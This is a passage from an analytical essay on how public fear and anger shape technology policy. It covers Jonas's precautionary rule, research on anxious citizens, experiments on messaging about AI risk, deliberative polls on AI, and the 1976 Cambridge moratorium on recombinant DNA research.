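Forecasts about new technology conflict, so Jonas added a rule for choosing between them. When humanity's existence or essential character is at stake, people should act on the bad prognosis, even if the good one is just as credible. Mistakes in evolution are tolerable because its steps are small, he argued, whereas technology takes large steps quickly. Technology also gathers momentum, so people choose more freely at the first step than at later ones. His main reason was that nobody has the right to stake humanity's existence on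 improvements it can do without, although a person may gamble with what is hers and a leader in an extreme emergency may even risk the nation's existence to prevent a supreme evil.

Like the maximin principle, Jonas's rule is open to the objection that it could stop any technology. A calculation that Jonas himself did not make shows how serious the problem is. Let *p* be the probability that a technology destroys humanity, *q* the probability that humanity perishes if people refuse the technology, *L* the loss if humanity perishes and *B* the benefit of going ahead. Refusing is better when (*p* − *q*)*L* is greater than *B*.

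If *L* is infinite, any excess of *p* over *q* outweighs any benefit. A vaccine with a one-in-a-billion chance of ending humanity would then be forbidden, however many lives it saved. A finite *L* gives a more sensible result. Counting only the roughly eight billion people now alive, that chance amounts to eight expected deaths, far fewer than the thousands of lives such a vaccine might save.

Jonas could reply that his rule covers only total stakes, but people can attach total stakes to almost any technology if mere possibility is enough. Like maximin, the rule also gives no guidance when a pause could end in catastrophe, because the right Jonas appeals to then counts against both pausing and continuing.

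Philosophers have since tried to narrow the rule. In a 2006 paper on the precautionary principle, Stephen Gardiner borrowed Rawls's conditions for following the maximin principle. Decision-makers must lack reliable probabilities, care little about gains above what the safe option guarantees, and face other options with outcomes they could hardly accept. Gardiner added that these outcomes must be realistic. Advanced AI arguably meets the first and third conditions. The second is much harder, because a person with an incurable illness may care a great deal about what AI could discover. This version at least gives people something definite to argue about, such as how realistic a scenario is, and it would not stop a technology merely because someone can tell a frightening story.

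Jonas also observed that people prophesy doom to prevent it, so it is unfair to mock them because the disaster never came. This defence works only if somebody acted on the warning. It does not cover the early alarm about GPT-2, because OpenAI released the full model before the end of 2019 and no great harm followed.

Jonas wanted whoever holds power to feel the right fear, but he doubted that voters would accept sacrifices for people who do not yet exist. He also considered whether an autocracy could impose those sacrifices more effectively, so his argument is not a simple defence of public emotion. Whether ordinary citizens reason better when they are afraid is a question for psychologists.

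### What anxiety does to citizens

The most influential argument is affective intelligence theory, which George Marcus, Russell Neuman and Michael MacKuen set out in a 2000 book. *Applying the Theory of Affective Intelligence to Support for Authoritarian Policies* (Marcus, Valentino and colleagues, 2019) states it as two axioms. The first is that enthusiasm and anger keep people relying on habits, such as supporting their usual party. Enthusiasm does this when the habits are working, and anger when a familiar enemy appears. The second is that fear loosens the habits and makes people search widely for information about the new situation, their options and possible allies.

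Marcus and colleagues hold that emotional reactions begin before conscious thought, rather than following from a judgement about who caused a threat and whether anyone can control it. These reactions run in parallel, so one person can feel fear and anger at the same time. The stronger of the two then determines whether that person relies on habit or starts to deliberate, so on this account reasoning depends on emotion to start.

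The theory led them to challenge Nussbaum and others who think fear drives people towards authoritarian leaders. They studied support for the far-right Front National among French conservatives around the time of the 2015 terrorist attacks. Anger strengthened the influence of ideology and authoritarian attitudes on that support, whereas fear weakened it. If the same holds for AI, a campaign that makes people angry will mostly activate their existing beliefs about big companies or government, and one that frightens them will make them more open to changing sides.

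Marcus and colleagues acknowledge that deliberation can end badly. They give the example of Athens' war with Sparta, in which Pericles persuaded the citizens to shelter behind walls instead of following their custom of meeting an enemy in the field. The plan defeated the Spartan tactics, but crowding in the city led to a plague that killed perhaps one in four Athenians, including Pericles.

Some experiments support the link between fear and attention to substance. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Emotional Citizen* describes one in which fearful participants were more likely to vote for the candidate who agreed with them on the issues, while angry participants' choices were unrelated to such agreement. Field evidence is more mixed. Schoen's *Economic crisis, anxiety, and the affective intelligence model* (2010) used a survey of voters in the 2009 German election, held during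 the financial crisis. Anxiety about the crisis weakened the effect of party loyalty on their votes. However, it did not raise their interest in politics or the campaign, and it had no sizeable effect on their media use or political conversations, although the theory predicts that anxious voters do extra research.

In 2008 the political scientists Jonathan Ladd and Gabriel Lenz questioned whether anxiety changes voters' preferences or the reverse. Much of the early evidence came from American election surveys that asked people whether a candidate had ever made them feel afraid. Voters who said their own party's candidate had frightened them were more likely to desert the party, which looked like anxiety overcoming habit. But voters who already dislike a candidate may report fear to express that dislike. *The anxious and ambivalent partisan* adds that anxiety about a candidate may simply lower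 support for that candidate, or that the survey question may measure mixed feelings about one's party.

Brader (2011), in *The Political Relevance of Emotions*, replied that Ladd and Lenz had taken too narrow a view of both the theory and the evidence. Experiments can avoid the dispute by making people anxious about something unrelated to any candidate, so that political preferences cannot have caused the anxiety. *The anxious and ambivalent partisan* used this design, and Marcus and colleagues count its results in favour of the theory. Ladd and Lenz's challenge still applies to most polling on AI. Someone who already distrusts technology companies may well tell a pollster that AI frightens her, so a poll in which worried people favour regulation cannot show that worry changed their minds.

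The political scientists Bethany Albertson and Shana Gadarian take a less favourable view of anxious citizens in *Anxiety in Democratic Life*, based on experiments on immigration, public health, terrorism and climate change. They argue that anxious people want protection above all, and that this shapes what they read and whom they trust. In one experiment, they asked some participants to write down their worries about immigration, then let everyone choose news stories. Those who had listed worries chose more stories about immigration, but leaned towards threatening ones about crime or undeserved benefits. They were also more likely to remember and agree with those stories, but only if they were Republicans. In their closing chapter, *Anxiety and Democratic Citizenship*, Albertson and Gadarian treat this as evidence against the claim that anxiety makes people set party loyalty aside.

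Anxious people also became more willing to trust people who seemed able to protect them. Worry about smallpox or flu raised trust in doctors and health agencies, which is useful if the experts are right. But many parents worried about autism trusted Andrew Wakefield, whose study linking it to a childhood vaccine was later debunked. On immigration, both Republicans and Democrats who felt anxious put more trust in Republican politicians, because the public saw immigration as that party's issue. On climate change, anxiety moved members of both parties towards Democratic policies. Advertisements had less effect than people's own worries, and Democrats who watched alarming ones about immigration did not change their views on policy.

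These results suggest that the remedies people are offered matter as much as how afraid they are. Anxious citizens back whatever policy they see as protective, and advocates present both an AI pause and a faster race against China as protection. The people whom anxious citizens are likely to trust as experts include executives who sell the technology. Albertson and Gadarian warn that without a full range of voices, anxious people may support "charlatans or madmen".

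### Fear in the pandemic

The COVID-19 pandemic tested these arguments against a real danger. Degerman, Flinders and Johnson wrote *In defence of fear* (2020) early in the pandemic, partly in reply to Nussbaum. She had discussed the national scare over Alar, a chemical sprayed on apples that news reports had linked to cancer, and thought the right response was "study, not panic". They replied that a shopper who switches to organic apples while scientists investigate is both afraid and reasonable, and that without some fear nobody would have paid for the study.

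Their reply works because the shopper gives up little by taking the precaution and can reverse it at any time. It is less convincing about growers, who lost sales during the scare, and it does not directly apply to a pause that makes many people give up a great deal.

Their larger claim is that in early 2020 governments and citizens were less afraid than the available evidence warranted. Western governments waited for conclusive research, and the delay cost lives. They contrast Britain's slow response with Denmark's faster one. They also dispute the common belief that fear comes from ignorance. People began to fear door handles and crowded rooms because they had learned how a virus spreads, and that fear changed habits and softened fixed political positions. More than 750,000 people in England volunteered to help the National Health Service, which counts against the idea that fear only isolates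 people.

The evidence is suggestive at best. Britain and Denmark differ in many ways besides how afraid their leaders were, and the article does not measure fear. It also criticises Sweden for its light restrictions. Sweden did suffer far more deaths than its Nordic neighbours in 2020, but its excess mortality over the whole pandemic was among the lowest in Europe. Even after the danger has arrived, it is hard to judge whether a level of fear was right.

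Degerman and colleagues acknowledge that fear had costs. Fear of the virus became fear of Asian people, who were insulted and attacked in several countries. Fear was also uneven. Many Somali Swedes, who were less likely to hear official advice in Swedish and had reason to distrust governments, seem to have feared the virus too little and died at higher rates. Governments postponed elections and restricted protest, and Degerman and colleagues worried that frightened citizens would come to prefer autocracy. Given these costs, a defence of fear is a case for governing it well, by giving people accurate warnings and some security, and by trying to prevent the fear from turning against a group of people.

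### Quiet politics

The political scientist Pepper Culpepper suggests comparing emotional decisions with those made when the public does not care, rather than with reasoned ones, as critics of public passion usually do. His book *Quiet Politics and Business Power* examined the rules on corporate takeovers in Europe and Japan, which few voters follow. Culpepper (2010) sums up the finding in its last chapter, *Business Power and Democratic Politics*, as "business power goes down as political salience goes up". When the public does not care, legislators defer to managers, who know the subject and have the lobbyists. Once the public does care, these advantages matter much less. Understanding Society's *Quiet politics* (2011), a summary of the book, cites the accounting firms' conflicts of interest, a dull topic until the energy company Enron collapsed.

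Mark Smith, another political scientist, found similar evidence when he examined more than 2,000 issues on which the US Chamber of Commerce had taken a position. The Chamber tended to lose unless public opinion was on its side, according to American Affairs.

Expert bodies can also be open to business influence. Culpepper (2021), in *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times*, points out that governments often hand technical issues to committees of managers or company appointees. This weakens Sunstein's case for insulating officials from the public. Sunstein could answer that better rules on appointments and conflicts of interest would help, but legislators have little reason to pass such rules when the public isn't paying attention.

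AI lobbying in Washington shows what policymaking without public emotion can look like. In *Generative Influence*, the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen counts more than 3,500 lobbyists who worked on AI issues at least once in 2025, a quarter of all those registered federally. The group concludes that they throttled federal regulation, but the count alone cannot establish that. Axios' *How AI swallowed tech lobbying in 2025* (2026) attributes much of the silence on regulating OpenAI and Anthropic to the White House, which wanted the companies to succeed.

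In *Pepper Culpepper Says Good Populism Can Save Democracy*, Culpepper told Kempf (2026) that ordinary people want regulation and guardrails, while elites and their donors want to "let it rip". He suspects that Amodei wants regulation only on his own terms. In Culpepper's view, public anger disciplines politicians and creates an opportunity for people who have worked on a solution for years to push it through. He does not think that angry citizens can design the law themselves.

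He and the political scientist Taeku Lee described one such window to Grossmann (2026), in *Can corporate scandals reinvigorate democracy?*. In 2010 Senator Carl Levin obtained about two million internal emails from the bank Goldman Sachs, and his staff found messages in which employees disparaged investments they were selling to clients. Levin questioned the bank's managers about them in public. Republicans had been blocking the Dodd-Frank financial regulation bill, but within days they stopped, although they still thought the bill was a mistake. In experiments across six countries, Lee and Culpepper also found that reading real news about a corporate scandal raised support for regulation. Adding the stories of individual victims made little difference, though Lee had expected it to.

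This argument is about which side wins, and that side may still be wrong. The Republicans who gave way in 2010 did so because defending Goldman Sachs on television had become too damaging to their reputations, the same pressure that Kuran and Sunstein saw at Love Canal. Companies can also win in public, as when Swiss business groups helped defeat an inheritance tax in a national vote by presenting it as a threat to small firms. And Culpepper's mechanism requires voters to share enough news to notice the same problem, which he thinks is becoming rarer.

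Attention doesn't last either. In 2018 Congress exempted a group of banks, including Silicon Valley Bank, from parts of Dodd-Frank. Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023. Culpepper regards this as the normal pattern, in which rules go too far after a scandal and companies then gradually weaken them.

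## Experiments on emotion, deliberation and opinion about AI

Much of the evidence on how fear and anger affect citizens comes from studies of elections, terrorism and immigration, but researchers have also run a few experiments on AI. In some, people read only a warning and answered questions immediately afterwards. In others, they read balanced material, questioned experts and discussed the issues with strangers, which is closer to what Burke expected of legislators.

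### Frightening and hopeful articles

For her master's dissertation at the University of Oxford, Johanna Roniger compared emotional appeals about AI catastrophe. She randomly divided 1,200 Americans into four groups. Three groups each read a different article, and a control group read none of them. All three articles said that AI was advancing rapidly and that future systems might cause a catastrophe because malicious people misused them or because nobody could control them. One article dealt only with the risks, another emphasised promising efforts to reduce them, and the third moved from fear to hope. Participants then reported what they had felt while reading and answered questions about risk and policy.

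The frightening article raised people's estimates of the risk most, followed by the mixed one and then the hopeful one. On a scale from 1 (extremely low) to 7 (extremely high), 9% of those who read the frightening article rated the risk of an existential catastrophe 7, compared with 2% of the control group. If the groups were equal in size, that is about 27 people in 300 compared with six. The share who rated the risk 1 was a third of the control group's. The frightening article had this effect although readers found it less credible than the others.

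It also raised support the most for a six-month pause on some AI development. Readers who reported more fear were more likely to support the pause, and readers who reported more hope were less likely to. Older people and women also supported it more.

Roniger also asked whether a federal agency should regulate AI the way the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. Readers of all three articles supported this more than the control group did. Support was highest among readers of the hopeful article, though the differences among the three articles were not statistically significant. Frightened readers were more supportive, but Roniger concluded that believing regulation would work mattered more.

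This difference matters for whether a measure fits the risk, because fear, unlike a belief that regulation works, is a judgement only about the danger and not about the remedy. If fear drives support for a pause, a frightening campaign could win public backing for one without convincing anyone that it would work.

Both the frightening and the hopeful article made people somewhat more likely to say they would look for more information and talk about the risks. Affective intelligence theory predicts this for fear, though not obviously for hope. People who say they will look for information may not do so.

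Roniger advises caution about her results, saying that she tested too many things without firm hypotheses and struggled to choose her statistical methods. A reader from the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on these dangers, pointed out that each emotion had only one article, so something else about the articles could explain the differences. Her account of how the articles worked is weaker than her comparison between them, because she randomly assigned the articles but not how afraid people felt. Readers who found the argument convincing may have reported more fear for that reason. Lightspeed Grants, a funding programme, helped her recruit enough participants.

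### Jobs, children and extinction

A frightening article may persuade people who have agreed to read it but still lose their attention to other warnings. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested how warnings about AI compete. On 20 and 21 October 2025 they surveyed 1,063 Americans about 18 short messages, three on each of six themes. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and the least compelling. Each respondent therefore saw each message about three times, for a total of about 3,500 views per message.

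Messages about jobs scored highest on average. Those about children also did very well and had the most consistent scores. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. Respondents more often chose messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least compelling. Existential risk came last overall and was worst or second-worst for most groups, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth of six.

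The team says openly that it wanted to find out how to mobilise people. Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants the public to demand stronger rules on AI, and their co-authors work for the agency Blue State and the think tank Centre for Future Generations. This aim does not make the ranking wrong, since the team tested all six themes the same way. But it led them to measure what raises demand for rules, and not whether the people they mobilised would understand the risk better or choose a better law.

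Three messages are also a small sample of what could be said on a theme. One message about mental health, in which AI "was a good therapist" until it made the speaker doubt reality, did badly enough to pull down its theme's average. Without it, respondents picked mental health messages as most and least compelling about equally often. The test also measured only which messages respondents found compelling, and they did not have to sign a petition or call a legislator. Focus groups gave reason to doubt that the leading theme would get people to act. Participants cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the threat to their own job with politics, because they thought it was up to them to retrain.

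Trippenbach and colleagues give three explanations for why messages about extinction did poorly: people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage less with dangers they can't relate to their own lives. The results count somewhat against the first explanation, because weapons of mass destruction also remind people of death and messages about them did better. The third fits better, since nearly everyone knows someone with a job or a child. The test was not designed to separate the three explanations.

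Part of this argument is now out of date. Trippenbach and colleagues wrote that years of warnings about extinction had failed to mobilise the public, and that people ranked AI low among their concerns. In 2026, AI overtook climate change in the AXA and Ipsos risk report, and in September warnings from company insiders alarmed Congress. Dire warnings can evidently influence legislators, even if they were the least compelling messages to the public a year earlier.

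The ranking may still hold. Rose (2026), in *Toward Representative AI Governance*, described growing public anxiety in June, with protests, boos at graduation ceremonies and warnings from the pope. The worries he listed from opinion polls were about jobs, mental health, misinformation and the environment, not extinction. Repeating the message test would not show whether warnings had become more persuasive overall, because respondents could only choose between them. If every warning had become twice as persuasive since 2025, the scores would be the same. A new test would need a group that saw no message, as Roniger's experiment had, to show whether extinction warnings now make people more willing to act.

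### Whether talk of extinction crowds out present harms

Some critics argue that warnings about extinction from AI distract people from harm it is already doing, such as biased decisions and misinformation, and that this suits AI companies. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people. They ran the first in February 2024 with 3,000 Americans, the second in May with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third in June with 4,800 Americans.

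In each experiment, one group read five headlines and opening lines about AI as a threat to humanity. Another read about present harms, another about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the texts would differ in topic but not in writing quality. Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing several dangers, how likely each danger was, and how large its impact would be.

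Reading about existential risk raised people's rating of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. Their concern about present harms did not consistently fall, and in the first experiment it rose by 0.18 points. In the second, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. The larger third experiment found no such drop. In all groups, people thought present harms were more likely than existential ones.

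Hoes says in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of attention to present ones. That is a fair reading for individuals. But the critics' worry is partly about institutions, which a survey cannot test. A legislative committee has a limited number of hearing days, so a hearing on superintelligence may replace one on biased hiring software. The participants also came from a paid online panel and answered soon after reading.

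The ratings also show little sign of the probability neglect that Sunstein describes. Participants rated existential risks as much less likely than present harms but about equal in impact, so they took little account of how much worse extinction would be. However, rating a list of outcomes stirs little emotion, and Sunstein's claim is about people who are feeling strong emotion.

### Anger, fear and dread

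Neither of these teams separated fear from anger. *Emotions and Policy Views* (Algan, Davoine and colleagues, 2025), co-written by the Harvard economist Stefanie Stantcheva, describes an experiment on climate change that did. In late 2024, Americans watched one of several videos. The frightening video showed desperate people trapped by wildfires in California. The video meant to cause anger also blamed the power company PG&E for starting the fire by failing to replace old hooks on its lines, and the government for favouring companies and not holding them to account.

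The angering video strengthened people's belief that humans cause climate change. It also raised support for measures such as carbon taxes and made people more willing to eat less meat or fly less. The frightening video had no significant effect on any of these.

The videos differed in content as well as in emotion. Viewers of the angering one learned that a company had been negligent, which is a reason to want stricter rules even without anger. But the video also strengthened the belief that humans are warming the planet, and a worn hook on a power line is no evidence for that. So anger, or a more general suspicion of companies, seems to have influenced that belief. The 2025 paper is an incomplete draft, and it gives the sample as 6,366 people in the text and 5,390 in a table.

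Just before the 2024 election, Algan and colleagues ran a companion experiment with about 3,500 Americans to test whether negative emotions change views on subjects unrelated to their cause. People who watched upsetting wildfire videos became more favourable to trade protection, restrictions on immigration, and redistribution. If the videos alone caused this shift, it supports Madison's suspicion of passion and is hard to reconcile with the view that emotions contain judgements about their objects. But the same participants had also answered questions worded to provoke anger about the policies themselves. Some of their anger was about trade, because one question asked what made them "really angry and revolted" about trade with countries such as China.

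The 2026 version of the paper, *The Rise of Anger*, reports that fear had "no detectable effect" on views about climate policy. It also reports that angry tweets by voters or members of Congress received around 60% more retweets than tweets with no emotion, and that anger in congressional speeches is at its highest level in a century and a half. A politician who wants attention for AI therefore has a reason to talk more about greedy executives than about technology that nobody understands. Lerner and Keltner found that angry people give lower estimates of risk, which suggests that the public could become keener to punish AI companies while taking the danger from their products less seriously. Nobody has shown this for AI, and testing it would require an experiment that measures both the desire to punish and the perceived risk.

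Fear changed opinions in Roniger's experiment but not in Stantcheva's. One possible reason is that most Americans already have settled views on climate change, whereas many had thought little about AI catastrophe before reading Roniger's articles. Another is that Roniger's articles contained an argument, whereas the frightening wildfire video mostly showed people in danger. Only the first explanation implies that frightening messages about AI should become less persuasive as AI becomes an ordinary political issue.

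The strength of the fear may matter as well. Psychologists surveyed 418 people in Britain about how strongly they felt each of ten emotions and how far they supported nine climate policies, such as higher carbon taxes. Support was higher among people who felt more fear and lower among people who felt more dread. The researchers suggest that dread is intense fear, and that moderate fear motivates people while extreme fear makes them defensive. They draw on communication researcher Kim Witte's 1992 theory that frightened people try to control the danger if they think they can avert it, and otherwise try to control their fear by rejecting the message. Roniger's finding about belief in regulation fits this theory, as does Aristotle's remark that nobody deliberates about hopeless things.

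The British result is fragile, however. The researchers tested ten emotions against three outcomes, and three of the thirty tests passed the usual 5% threshold, when one or two would be expected to pass by chance alone. The emotions, together with gender, explained only about 5% of the differences in support for the policies. They did not reliably predict whether people would do a tedious task to get trees planted. The researchers wanted to study emotions unrelated to climate change, but measured them after participants had seen material meant to encourage climate action, so some of the fear was probably about the climate. The study was also a survey, and support for climate policy may affect what people feel as much as the reverse.

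### What people conclude after deliberating

All these studies measured reactions within minutes, whereas a deliberative poll measures what people think after they have had time to learn. Organisers survey a random sample, give its members balanced briefing material, let them discuss it in small groups and question competing experts, and then survey them again. James Fishkin, a political scientist at Stanford University, devised the method.

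The largest deliberative poll on AI with published figures took place over a weekend in October 2023. Meta, the owner of Facebook, ran it with Fishkin's Deliberative Democracy Lab and the consultancy Behavioural Insights Team (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024, *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*). The 1,545 participants came from four countries that Meta chose: Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. They met by video on a platform that managed the queue of speakers, encouraged quiet people to talk and stepped in if anyone was uncivil. A control group of 1,108 people answered the same surveys without deliberating.

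| Share of participants who agreed, before → after | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI has a positive impact | 77.6% → 81.7% | 56.4% → 61.0% | 65.8% → 74.6% | 49.8% → 54.4% |
| Chatbots replicate biases in their training data | 47.7% → 50.6% | 56.2% → 60.1% | 52.6% → 63.9% | 57.3% → 69.0% |
| Chatbots should use past conversations even if the user is not informed | 41.6% → 30.2% | 33.7% → 24.7% | 44.9% → 37.9% | 43.7% → 34.0% |
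| Chatbots should use them if the user is informed and can delete the history | 77.4% → 83.4% | 78.2% → 81.4% | 74.6% → 87.8% | 67.3% → 78.0% |

After deliberating, people were more favourable to AI, more aware of its biases and less willing to let chatbots use their conversations without telling them. Deliberation made them more selective rather than simply calmer or more alarmed. They accepted the use of personal data when users knew about it and could delete their history, and rejected it when users did not know.

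The control group allows a stricter test. In Brazil, Spain and the United States, support for using past conversations without informing the user fell significantly more among participants than in the control group. In Germany the difference was too small to rule out chance. Chang and colleagues made this comparison for 36 ratings in each of the four countries, and 30 of the 144 differences were statistically significant, when about seven would be expected by chance. So deliberation changed some opinions, but on most questions there was no detectable difference between people who had deliberated and people who had not.

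The results may also depend on who attended. YouGov, a polling company, interviewed 16,344 people, and about a third said they were interested. The organisers invited 3,974 of these, and 39% took part. Chang and colleagues call the participants highly representative, and they weighted the results by age, gender and education. But this weighting does not correct for curiosity, and people who give up a weekend to discuss chatbots may react to evidence differently from those who don't. The share of participants who had used a chatbot also rose during the event, from 59.5% to 71.3% in the United States. Such an event may help an AI company win customers as well as consult the public.

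Participants rated 38 proposals about how chatbots should behave, including whether a chatbot should reveal that it is a machine, which sources it should draw on and whether users may have romantic relationships with it. None concerned whether companies should build more powerful systems or how fast.

Stanford's later polls also dealt with AI already in use. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* reports that in October 2025, 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed Colorado's law on algorithms that make decisions about people in areas such as work, health care and housing. The organisers compared them with control groups of 273 and 67 people, respectively. The Colorado group was too small for precise estimates, since a result of 50% in a random sample of 52 has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points.

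In November 2025 another 503 people, in the United States and India, discussed AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks for a user. Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft were partners in the forum, and academics and civil society groups checked the briefing material for balance. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones. They were open to riskier uses with safeguards, such as requiring the user's approval before an agent completes an action. An approval rule suits partners that want to sell agents, but cautious people might also choose it for themselves, and the poll cannot distinguish between these explanations.

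Members of citizens' assemblies, sometimes called citizens' juries, write recommendations as well as rating other people's. In 2025 the AI Center of EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, convened 40 randomly selected residents of French-speaking Switzerland. The center obtained 7,000 random addresses, balanced by age and sex, from the national statistical office and surveyed the public before the assembly met. The center's *Citizen's Assembly on AI* reports 20 proposals centred on privacy, transparency and meaningful human control. The survey covered 734 people, so it cannot show how the 40 members changed their minds.

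The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy* reported that about 150 randomly chosen citizens from all 27 European Union countries gave the European Commission 23 recommendations on strengthening democracy after a three-month process. AI was one of many topics. The Commission promised that the proposals would inform its work, but this does not oblige it to adopt them.

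None of Stanford's three polls on AI was about a pause. Roniger showed that frightened people are more likely to support a pause, and the polls showed that people who deliberate often change their minds about chatbots, but neither shows whether support for a pause would last through deliberation. A poll could test this by asking participants about a pause and about their fear before and after a weekend of discussion. If support stayed high after they had heard about the costs, the risk that China would gain an advantage and the difficulty of enforcement, critics would find it hard to attribute it to panic. If support fell sharply, campaigners would have to explain why the informed opinion of a random sample should count for less than the public's first reaction.

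### The objection that panels take the politics out

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Hahrie Han object that panels like these remove the politics from democracy. Besides holding opinions, citizens in a democracy form movements, unions and parties, bargain with their opponents and threaten to vote officials out. People chosen by lot go home when the event is over, and companies and legislators have no reason to fear them.

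Love Canal lends the objection some support. The two relocation orders covered about 940 families, perhaps 3,000 people in a state of more than 17 million. A random sample of 500 New Yorkers would probably have included none of them. A panel might have judged the science better than the officials did, but Lois Gibbs's neighbours got a hearing because they organised and got angry. Similarly, a random sample will include few of the people a pause on AI would hurt most, such as researchers who lose their jobs. Culpepper's findings on business power also support the objection, since lobbyists lose influence when voters pay attention, and a panel that few people have heard of attracts little attention.

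The other weakness is that whoever convenes a panel chooses the question, so a company can choose one it finds acceptable. Participants in Meta's panel could tell the company how to handle personal data, but a protest movement could have demanded something Meta did not want to discuss.

*The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation*, by Fishkin and his co-authors, argues that people who volunteer to take part are unlikely to represent everybody else or to have heard the other side, while ordinary polls record opinions that people have barely thought about. It argues that a deliberating sample shows what the whole public would think under good conditions. The AI Risk Inquiry, which a peace group ran for volunteers, illustrates the problem with self-selection. After five weeks of study and discussion, its members agreed unanimously on a set of policies, which Peace Magazine published in *Project Save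 the World's "AI Risk Inquiry" Final Recommendations* (2026). Their agreement is weak evidence of what the wider public would conclude, because they joined out of existing worry about the subject.

The two positions conflict only if panels replace movements. A panel can hear people like the Love Canal families as witnesses, and a movement can demand that legislators respond to a panel's findings. Opposing sides could also write the question together. If Irreplaceable, which wants to halt all frontier development, and the Cato Institute, which sees no emergency, agreed on the briefing material for a poll on a pause, neither could easily dismiss the result. Rose likewise wants to use public anxiety as a reason to consult people. But he works at IBM, and he expects consultation to ease anxiety and encourage people to adopt AI. Farrell and Han warn about this outcome, in which a company consults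 the public and its anger goes away without anyone having to give something up.

AI could make deliberation cheap enough for millions of people. In one experiment, 4,088 Americans discussed 65 policy proposals with leading AI models, and their opinions tended to shift in the same direction as in earlier deliberative polls on the same proposals. That is encouraging for topics such as tax or housing policy. But the companies that make the models have a financial stake in whether AI is paused, so on that topic it would be hard to convince a suspicious public that even a fair model was fair.

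Even if a panel were perfect, a legislator who wanted to follow it would still have to win the next election among voters who, unlike the panel's members, had not heard the experts. Edmund Burke followed his own judgement on the issues and lost his seat in Bristol.

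## Two earlier pauses after public alarm, in gene research and nuclear power

Two governments have responded to public alarm about a technology with a short moratorium and a commission. Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted some genetic research in 1976, and Germany shut its oldest nuclear reactors in 2011. Cambridge then let the research go ahead under strict rules and became a centre of the biotechnology industry. Germany gave up nuclear power and burned more coal than it otherwise would have. These outcomes cannot prove that either decision was good or bad at the time, but they help in checking the reasons people gave for it.

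### The scientists' own moratorium

Researchers make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different sources, often different species. In 1971 a scientist objected to a colleague's plan to put SV40, a virus that causes tumours in some animals, into the gut bacterium *E. coli*. He feared that the altered bacterium would escape and cause a new disease, and the colleague dropped the experiment, according to Park and Thacher (1977) in *Dealing With Experts*. In 1974 leading molecular biologists, including Paul Berg of Stanford University, published a letter in *Science* and *Nature* agreeing to put off further experiments for the time being, according to *A Controversy On Tape*.

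In February 1975 biologists met lawyers and journalists at the Asilomar conference centre in California. Scheffler (2025) writes in *Asilomar Goes Underground* that by then most participants assumed gene research would go on, so they discussed the conditions for it. One participant, Capron, remembered the others as "mostly worked up about how exciting it will be to do the work" (WBHM, *50 years after a seminal conference, big questions about biotechnology remain*).

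The biologists decided to match the safeguards to the hazard. They ranked laboratories from P1 to P4. A P3 laboratory restricts access and keeps its air pressure low so that air flows inwards, and a P4 laboratory adds air locks, showers and treatment of waste. Researchers would also use weakened bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside the laboratory. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most American biomedical research, issued guidelines based on this approach in June 1976. Park and Thacher, writing in the magazine of the left-wing group Science for the People, complained that most of the panel that drafted the guidelines already used the technique or planned to. People living near the laboratories had no part in the process.

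### Cambridge's hearings and its citizens' board

Harvard University wanted to build a P3 laboratory in Cambridge. It gave public notice in the classified advertisements of a local newspaper, describing the project as a renovation of space for work on cells and viruses, without mentioning recombinant DNA. Several Harvard biologists objected to the laboratory on safety grounds, and on 8 June 1976 the weekly *Boston Phoenix* ran a cover story headed "Biohazards at Harvard".

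The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, called public hearings. He had feuded with Harvard for years and had once proposed turning Harvard Yard into a car park. The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'* recalls his warning of a creation that "slips beyond control and turns around to destroy the creator". One residents' group wrote that an accident could be worse than a nuclear explosion, because people would die slowly.

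The first warnings came from biologists who had their own grounds for them, and Nobel laureates took both sides, although the episode looks like the start of an availability cascade with Vellucci as its entrepreneur. Vellucci also asked some good questions, such as whether a P4 laboratory in an unpopulated area would be safer than a P3 laboratory in one of the country's most crowded cities. Scheffler credits him with turning a question of research policy into one of public health, over which Massachusetts cities had long had legal powers.

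Berg, who had led the call for caution two years earlier, urged the council not to stop the research. In a letter of 2 July, Berg (1976) called the risks "largely conjectural", said the NIH guidelines were stricter than the evidence required, and warned against "self-appointed vigilante groups". He also suggested that the city could help monitor compliance with the guidelines, which is close to what it eventually did.

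On 7 July the council voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion* (1976). That account, written within weeks of the vote, says the moratorium covered only experiments needing P3 or P4 laboratories, whereas Scheffler describes a halt to all recombinant DNA work. The council later extended it by three months and then by another 30 days. Dalton reported in *DNA, Eventually* that Vellucci had wanted 90 days.

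The council also asked the city manager, James Sullivan, to appoint a review board, and he explained his choices in a letter of 6 August (City of Cambridge, 1976). Some people had advised him to mix supporters, opponents and neutral citizens, but he thought the two camps would spend their time trying to win over the neutral members. Others wanted a board of scientists, but scientists were the ones who disagreed, and he doubted he could find knowledgeable ones without fixed opinions. So he picked residents from different walks of life, including a structural engineer, a public health nurse, a nun who worked for a hospital, a specialist in infectious diseases and a former mayor. The city's health commissioner was to chair the board but gave up his vote because of a possible conflict of interest.

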